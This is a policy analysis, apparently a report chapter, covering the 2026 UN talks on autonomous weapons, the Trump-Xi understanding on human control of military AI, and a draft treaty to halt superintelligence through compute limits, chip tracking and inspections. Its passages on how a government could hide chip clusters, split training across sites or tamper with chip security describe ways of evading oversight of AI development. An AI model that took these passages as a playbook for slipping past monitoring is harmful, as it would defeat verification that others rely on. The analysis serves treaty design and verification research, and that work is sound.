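Russia has repeatedly used the consensus rule to block or delay the talks. In 2021 it and other opponents stopped a group of government experts from submitting a report on autonomous weapons. The review conference that year could agree only on ten more days of discussion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 Russian objections used up more than a day of a three-day meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The members then gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an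 instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be a treaty.

The group of experts met for ten days a year and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The experts had agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human judgment and control to comply with the law of war, and on ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

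Russia and the United States had weakened the text first. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, as well as the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The remaining text calls for human control but gives outsiders little basis for judging whether a particular weapon is under such control.

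### The vote in New York

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The resolution needed only a majority, and 163 countries voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not oblige countries to negotiate.

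The first such resolution, in 2023, had received 164 votes. It requested only a report and the views of governments, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Support therefore held steady as the demand grew stronger, but the opponents changed. India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Israel and North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained in 2023.

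### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, so the members could not adopt an agenda. Campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The dispute forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

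About 100 countries wanted a mandate to negotiate legally binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. In early October the United States had suggested taking five years to prepare a non-binding agreement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

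Negotiators finished before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The mandate they adopted gives the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026.

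Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The 2021 conference had already used "elaborate" for the experts' work. The members have now set a date for producing an instrument, which is some progress. But the consensus rule still applies, so a single country could block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

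### Who opposed binding rules

News reports disagree about who was most to blame. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, although the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. A Swissinfo summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate and explains its military interest. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*. These reports are compatible, because both governments opposed a commitment to binding rules but Russia did far more to disrupt the conference.

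Russia had explained its position at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions, because existing law already applied to weapons that use AI. He said human control was important but that each state should choose how to exercise it. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. In a 2025 statement, Russia praised the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' "legitimate defence interests".

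The United States made a more direct argument about rivals. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that the time was not right for a binding treaty. It feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that complied, and it preferred voluntary principles based on Pentagon policy. At the expert group's meeting in March 2026, American delegates again refused fixed thresholds for human control that might constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

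China has avoided taking a clear side. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", and The Guardian listed it among the countries open to a new protocol, yet it abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". While the United States and Russia oppose a treaty, China can express support for one without having to accept any limits.

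Israel and India have also tried to keep the subject narrow. Along with China, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and others, they insisted on discussing only "lethal" autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. Their critics reply that the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill.

Even governments that want rules want some of these weapons. The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, referred to the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" in its 2025 *UNGA 1C80*. The Guardian reports that Britain, France and Germany were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO members supported a new protocol or were open to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a leading advocate of a treaty, would prohibit only weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and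 weapons aimed directly at people, and would restrict the rest. Few participants have therefore asked armies to give up autonomy altogether.

### Why armies want autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its operator, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The drone may then miss or crash. If onboard software can recognise the target and steer towards it, the drone can continue the attack without the link. Jamming therefore gives an army a reason to add autonomy even if it would prefer to keep a person in control throughout.

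Speed is another reason armed forces want autonomous weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies have long used guns that can fire automatically. Commanders also want to plan faster than their opponents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster and gain an advantage by acting first.

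Autonomy also reduces the number of people an army needs. If each drone needs a pilot, an army can fly only as many at once as it has trained pilots. Experts told RBC-Ukraine that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of steering each one. The manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but say a person will still decide whether to strike. Autonomous weapons are also relatively cheap to make, which appeals to armies that lose many drones. Stop Killer Robots warns that the low cost could help the weapons spread quickly.

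Both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. These drones do not necessarily choose their own targets; an operator may select a tank, for example, and let the drone steer itself for the last part of its flight. Activists quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have in a few instances used drones that can strike independently, but not yet on a large scale.

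AI can reduce human control even when a person approves every strike. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3. The same report says American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people could have worked on the list, and they may have checked some targets days earlier, so the figure does not prove that anyone was careless. But a rule requiring a human decision would have little effect if the person had only seconds to approve each target the system recommended.

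Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to expand the use of AI and drones. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system shortly before the Geneva conference.

### Why inspectors would struggle

A drone might find a vehicle, mark it on the operator's screen and wait for permission to attack. A software update could let it attack without waiting, with no change to its appearance, explosives or range, so neither a satellite nor an inspector measuring it could tell the two versions apart. The missiles banned by the INF Treaty were much easier to recognise from their size and test flights.

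Inspectors could ask to read the software, but they would then learn how the weapon recognises its targets, which an enemy could use to deceive it. This is again the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. Even a government that agreed to show its code could install another version when a war began, so breakout would take only as long as updating the drones.

Weapons could instead keep a secure record of who approved each attack, which investigators could examine afterwards. But the army that carried out the attack would usually hold the record, or the explosion would destroy it. Wreckage might show that a drone had a chip powerful enough to choose a target, but not whether the drone had actually chosen one. According to Anews, public information often cannot establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

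The limits discussed in Geneva therefore put rivals in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. A drone that can operate despite jamming helps an army whether or not its enemy has one, and the enemy would have trouble proving a violation. A treaty might still restrain armies that care about the law or fear prosecution, as the State Department's complaint about countries "that actually comply" implies. It would do less to reassure those armies about an enemy that didn't care about the law or fear prosecution.

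### What Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen

While the delegates in Geneva were arguing over procedure, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

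China's official account was less specific. Its state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This wording describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention military decisions. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

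Bessent's two sentences are wide open to interpretation. A person could be "involved" by launching a hundred drones and letting them choose their own targets. A single drone attack might not count as a major action. Liao supported the principle but warned that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. Bessent also didn't mention any way for either country to check what the other was doing.

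American officials also told the Geneva conference that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the United States still would not commit to a binding treaty. It had supported the principle while opposing a text before. In December 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, as did Russia, Britain and France, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A government may vote against such a demand because it does not want other countries to define its obligations, not because it plans to let machines launch nuclear weapons. The understanding in Shenzhen suggests that rivals can agree on human control in principle, but it did not require either country to make any change that the other could verify.

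### From drones to superintelligence

The talks support one part of the argument that military rivalry would defeat a moratorium. The countries most able to build autonomous weapons wanted them more than a limit on them, even though the proposed rules would have left many of the weapons legal. A moratorium would require more of the United States and China, because it would stop all work towards superintelligence. If a government expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage, it would also have more to gain from refusing a moratorium than from refusing limits on drones. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins".

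But armies value drones because they expect the drones to attack the enemy. If a superintelligence's makers could not control it, they could not rely on it as a weapon, and like a biological weapon, it might harm the side that used it. All the governments in Geneva, including those that opposed a treaty, endorsed some form of human control. A government could keep its autonomous drones and, without contradicting itself, refuse to build a system it expected to lose control of.

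This reasoning depends on what leaders believe. An official who thinks engineers will solve the control problem will see superintelligence as an extremely useful weapon, which makes the talks on drones a much closer precedent. A disagreement about reliability can also turn into a dispute over who decides how a system is used. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US defence department use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove important for defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them. The department, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

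The dispute concerned existing models, not superintelligence, and Anthropic objected partly on grounds of reliability. Even so, the dispute is evidence against assuming that a developer's warnings would persuade a government to hold back. The department could insist that the decision belonged to the government, not a supplier, without believing that the models were ready for such weapons.

The talks in Geneva also failed partly because of the forum, whose consensus rule let Russia hold up 127 other countries. Russia would have no such power over an agreement between the United States and China, which could begin a moratorium themselves and try to bring in others later. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have considered avoiding the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty outside the convention. Willing countries could then move faster, but the main military powers could stay out. An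 agreement on superintelligence that left out either the United States or China would not bind one of the two countries it most needed to restrain.

### The price of a military exemption

A moratorium could exempt narrow military systems, such as software that flies a drone, much as Scher and colleagues would exempt self-driving cars. This exemption would answer much of the argument from military rivalry.

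The difficulty is deciding what inspectors may see. Armed forces would want to keep their data centres secret, but the chips in those data centres could also train a forbidden model. Suppose a treaty exempted a military site with 50,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses AI chips by the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In 90 days the site could perform

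50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

This is more than the 10^25 to 10^26 operations that Aguirre estimated for training models in the GPT series. The size of the site is invented, but the calculation shows that an exemption for one large military data centre could cover the work that a moratorium was supposed to stop. To keep a 90-day run below 10^24 operations, the treaty could exempt only about 320 H100-equivalents in total. Even that limit would fail if the army ran the chips for longer or improved its software.

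Labelling a system "narrow" or "defensive" would not solve this, because inspectors would still have to judge what it was for, as under the Biological Weapons Convention. Military planners also want systems that do more than recognise tanks. The dispute with Anthropic concerned general-purpose models, which can analyse intelligence, write software and help with research. A government could call such a model a planning tool while making it steadily more capable.

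The nuclear inspection system has a related gap. Standard safeguards agreements let a country without nuclear weapons remove material from inspection for a military use other than a bomb, such as a submarine reactor. Chips in an exempt data centre would also be outside inspection, and their owner could switch them to forbidden work without even moving them.

Treaty drafters could exempt weapons but not the large computers used to train their software. Armies could keep private the small chips inside their drones and the settings that determine when they fire. Any larger collection of chips would remain open to inspection, whoever owned it. Inspectors would not try to verify human control of individual weapons, which they could hardly do anyway, but they would still have a chance of detecting work towards superintelligence.

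Armed forces would still have to admit inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted this at missile bases, where inspectors could count warheads under covers. A similar check on a data centre would have to show what the chips were doing without revealing the military plans or intelligence they were processing. Until someone develops a method that both sides trust, exempting a government's large military sites to win its signature would give its rival reason to suspect secret projects there.

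## A draft treaty against superintelligence: limits and detection

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed design for a moratorium, a full treaty text with fifteen articles and notes on the precedents for each. The treaty would cover military data centres. Inspectors at sensitive sites would use more automated checks and foreigners would have less access, but inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this special treatment unfair.

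The treaty's drafters believe it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it soon. Its success depends largely on whether inspectors could find the world's AI chips and tell what they were being used for.

### Why the limit is on computing power

The first article of the draft bans superintelligence, but the ban would not work on its own. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, either. Inspectors enforcing a rule based on ability might therefore discover a violation only after the dangerous system existed.

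Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but they limit training compute because developers can calculate it before training starts. A numerical limit also avoids disputes about intent, which weaken the biological weapons ban. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever purpose they state.

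The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar substitute in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap made it harder to develop larger warheads, and neither country had to inspect the other's designs.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban training above a low limit of 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many.

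### The limits

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
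| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

The limit on undeclared clusters is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. At the speed and 40 percent use assumed earlier for a military data centre, sixteen H100s would perform

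16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

They would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because their assumptions are more favourable to a cheat. They assume 50 percent use and less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast.

The margin is much smaller for someone who starts with an existing model. Sixteen chips could exceed the limit on further training in about six months under the first set of assumptions, or ten weeks under the second. A violator could therefore break this rule with a published model and a cluster small enough to own legally without declaring it.

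### Who would run the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under the council would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under the draft treaty, members could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council could approve an inspection only by consensus, which would give Washington and Beijing the control they would probably demand and also let each of them block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would keep inspectors out, though it might arouse suspicion, since the United States and China would also gather their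 own intelligence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule that bars members from refusing a short-notice inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that nobody has ever used this rule, and suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches instead.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective. One option they mention is for American and Chinese officials to install switches that could permanently disable each other's clusters.

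They do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, and describe one possible path. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each country would start tracking its own chips. The two countries would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits, test inspection methods together and bring in other countries only after taking these steps.

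The early steps on this path would not stop anyone from training larger models, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that every delay leaves more chips to find.

### Following the chips

Tracking new chips is the easiest part of the plan. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors in them. The most advanced factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. That memory helps inspectors tell an AI chip from a phone chip made in the same factory.

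Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chip-making machines would need the approval of both the United States and China. Otherwise a country could join the treaty, build up its factories and then leave. The council could also cap the number of chips made each year. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under an arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

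None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, although no international tracking system exists yet. China is developing its own chip industry, which it would have to open to inspectors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of where enforcement would fail, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, and probably not for some years. If simpler factories became good enough to make them, those factories would still be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

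Existing chips are a bigger problem. The draft gives members 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit and put it in a monitored facility. Companies could keep their large data centres, and owners of small clusters could use their chips remotely after moving them. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

The deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect registering the smallest to take up to two years.

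Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth hunting for even if, as some critics point out, new ones will soon outnumber them. In their view, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Gathered in one place, 100,000 of these chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 300 times the banned amount.

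Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. But investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. The facilities in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 percent of the chips.

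AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, and a violator could not easily replace hidden ones if every chip factory was monitored. The risk from old stocks would therefore be greatest at the start of the treaty, when inspectors had the least experience.

### Finding hidden data centres

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of power and must remove the same amount of heat. It could fit into a 2,000-square-metre building, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look out of place on a building that small. Satellites can spot this equipment without the host's permission. Smaller data centres use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

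The times in this table assume 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent use, as before.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | A very large building and power supply |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

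The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from one computer program that recognises them in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres if the local power company cooperated. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites to check. Small facilities would be hard to pick out, because there are millions of medium-sized businesses that each use about as much electricity as a facility with 100 H100-equivalents.

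These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Even a site at the bottom of that range could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than 100 times the banned amount.

Satellites cannot enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, because a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month and would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Inspectors would need supply records or a tip from someone who knew about the site.

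### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre would need to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Inspectors could fit slower connections between the chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference.

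They could also measure the site's power use and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare each computation and then repeat a sample to see whether the results matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks inside the chips, checks outside them and checks that rely on staff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster and comparing it with the operator's account, though this method covers only declared chips.

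Inspectors and surveillance cameras are available now, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. But most technical checks are still proposals or prototypes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop good monitoring inside the chips, with weaker versions possible in months. A determined government could probably tamper with the security features on today's chips.

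If inspectors at the site still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is off than to interpret its computations, but its owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

Another approach is to inspect the companies as well as the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing use, and question employees. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspections could begin without new technology. They could make it very difficult to hide a large project inside a known company, but they would not reveal a laboratory unknown to the inspectors. To find such laboratories, AI Frontiers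 proposes using evidence from chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.

Monitoring inference may be harder than monitoring training. An existing model could help design its successor, so inspectors would have to know what people were asking it to do. Companies already use software to detect forbidden requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but users can disguise their requests. It would also be hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the software covered every relevant chip.

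In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use in AI research to matter much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect.

### Watching the researchers

The draft would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training models across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

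The limit on chips would do little to enforce these rules. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The treaty would let people own twice that many without declaring them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. If they used a declared data centre, inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar methods, but researchers could avoid this check by using a secret one.

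Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred may be essential to progress at the frontier. Inspectors could interview them and check where they worked. Scher and colleagues list 28 possible measures, ranging from signed statements by employees to undercover operations. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly. Software that searched a company's code for forbidden research without revealing the company's secrets would need more development, and lie detectors are unreliable.

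Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find a secret project. He suggests rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers and their families could also receive asylum. But a government can vet the members of a secret project and threaten their relatives.

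Automation could make informants even scarcer. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems could do the research, such a project would mainly need chips and copies of a capable model.

Scher acknowledges that a government could use the monitoring of researchers to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. That is a reason to accept some monitoring if the danger is real, but researchers would still be exposed to abuse by their own governments.

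### How better algorithms would erode the limit

Software progress raises the "effective compute" that a fixed limit allows, meaning the number of operations the old methods would have needed for the same result. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the effective compute allowed under a limit *C* after *t* years is

*C* × *g*^*t*.

It reaches ten times the original limit after log 10 / log *g* years, which is about two years and one month if the yearly improvement is threefold and ten months if it is sixteenfold.

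The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or an annual improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. At those rates, reaching the tenfold mark could take as little as 17 months or as long as almost four years. If AI systems took over much of the research, progress might be faster than anything in the historical data.

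Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar discovery during a moratorium could suddenly make the compute limit too high. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, and others help small runs more, so a single annual rate may not describe what a small secret project could gain.

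The limit on undeclared clusters would weaken in the same way. After two years of threefold annual improvement, 16 chips could do the work of 144 at the start, and a violation that would have taken five years would take less than seven months.

These figures assume that research continues at its current pace, but the draft is meant to stop much of it. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain would take at least 21 years instead of two. It probably wouldn't slow that much, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and use AI to do more of the work. Even so, the treaty's lifespan depends more on how well the research ban works than on the exact compute limit.

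The technical body could respond to progress by lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limits drop. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones would remain possible, though more expensive.

### Published models and scattered training

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many, and nobody can recall every copy. Scher and colleagues accept this and use the lower limit on further training to try to prevent only large modifications. They also admit that their plan works much better if countries adopt it before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would need to control inference too, and if someone had published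 its weights, inspectors would have to find every group of chips able to run it.

Developers could also try to spread a forbidden training run across many small sites. This would still be illegal, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection or work together on a task, but the run would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research on decentralised training, and they acknowledge that success in this field would seriously weaken the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that training could move to consumer graphics cards, which their analysis does not cover.

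### Secret state projects and espionage

A government could declare most of its chips and hide the rest. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they recognised the military importance of superintelligence. The treaty relies on each government to help find the chips in its own country, and it would be hard to prove that a government was sabotaging the search. In his 2026 paper, Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

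Detection could still work. To stay hidden, a secret project would have to obtain chips, power and staff without leaving evidence in any system its rivals were monitoring. But the United States and China would each have to decide how much risk of a hidden project to accept.

To protect honest governments' secrets, the draft would let inspectors examine training data and code only under supervision. It would also require a record of what they examined and forbid them to take data away. The inspected country would have to approve the members of any short-notice inspection team. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

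AI Frontiers argues that inspections would reveal little that foreign spies could not already get. Employees move between companies and talk about their work, and governments can bribe staff or break into computer systems. This argument is reasonable for today's commercial secrets, but less convincing for military data centres, which have much better security, and for any company that improves its security.

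Leaks could also make the treaty less stable. If inspectors learned an American company's best methods and the treaty later collapsed, China could resume development from a stronger position. The United States would then have less time to respond, even if China had kept every rule until then.

### Higher limits are easier to check

Other proposals would allow much more computing. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose central rule was a global cap on training compute. Miotti's later proposal, *A Narrow Path*, sets the ban at 10^27 operations, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

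Aguirre's ban starts at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's draft. He would require a licence above 10^25 and limit the speed of a computing system to 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. His plan relies on licences, records of where chips are and ways to switch them off remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten found no measures in it for detecting hidden chips.

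A higher limit would need fewer such measures. A secret site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilization would take about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, but three days to reach 10^24. If a facility were large enough to break Aguirre's limit within a few months, satellites would have a good chance of finding it.

Under the higher limit, however, developers could legally train models larger than those in the GPT series, and nobody knows whether such models would be safe. Algorithmic progress would also make models trained within the limit more capable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 operations will achieve in a little over six years what 10^27 achieve today. Governments that chose the higher limit would give up those six years of safety margin at the start, but they could check compliance with the tools they already have.

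## Enforcing a halt by sanctions, sabotage or force

If other governments find a forbidden AI project, they have to persuade the violator to give it up, or disable it themselves, before it succeeds. They could start by publishing their evidence, then impose sanctions, cut off the supply of AI chips, sabotage the project's computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The later steps can stop a project faster, but they are more likely to start a war.

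### Exposure, sanctions and chips

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another must first ask for an explanation. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but they think even five may be too long for AI.

If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

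Exposure alone may achieve little. Soviet leaders kept denying their biological weapons programme even after a defector revealed it. But exposure at least warns other governments, which can then prepare stronger measures.

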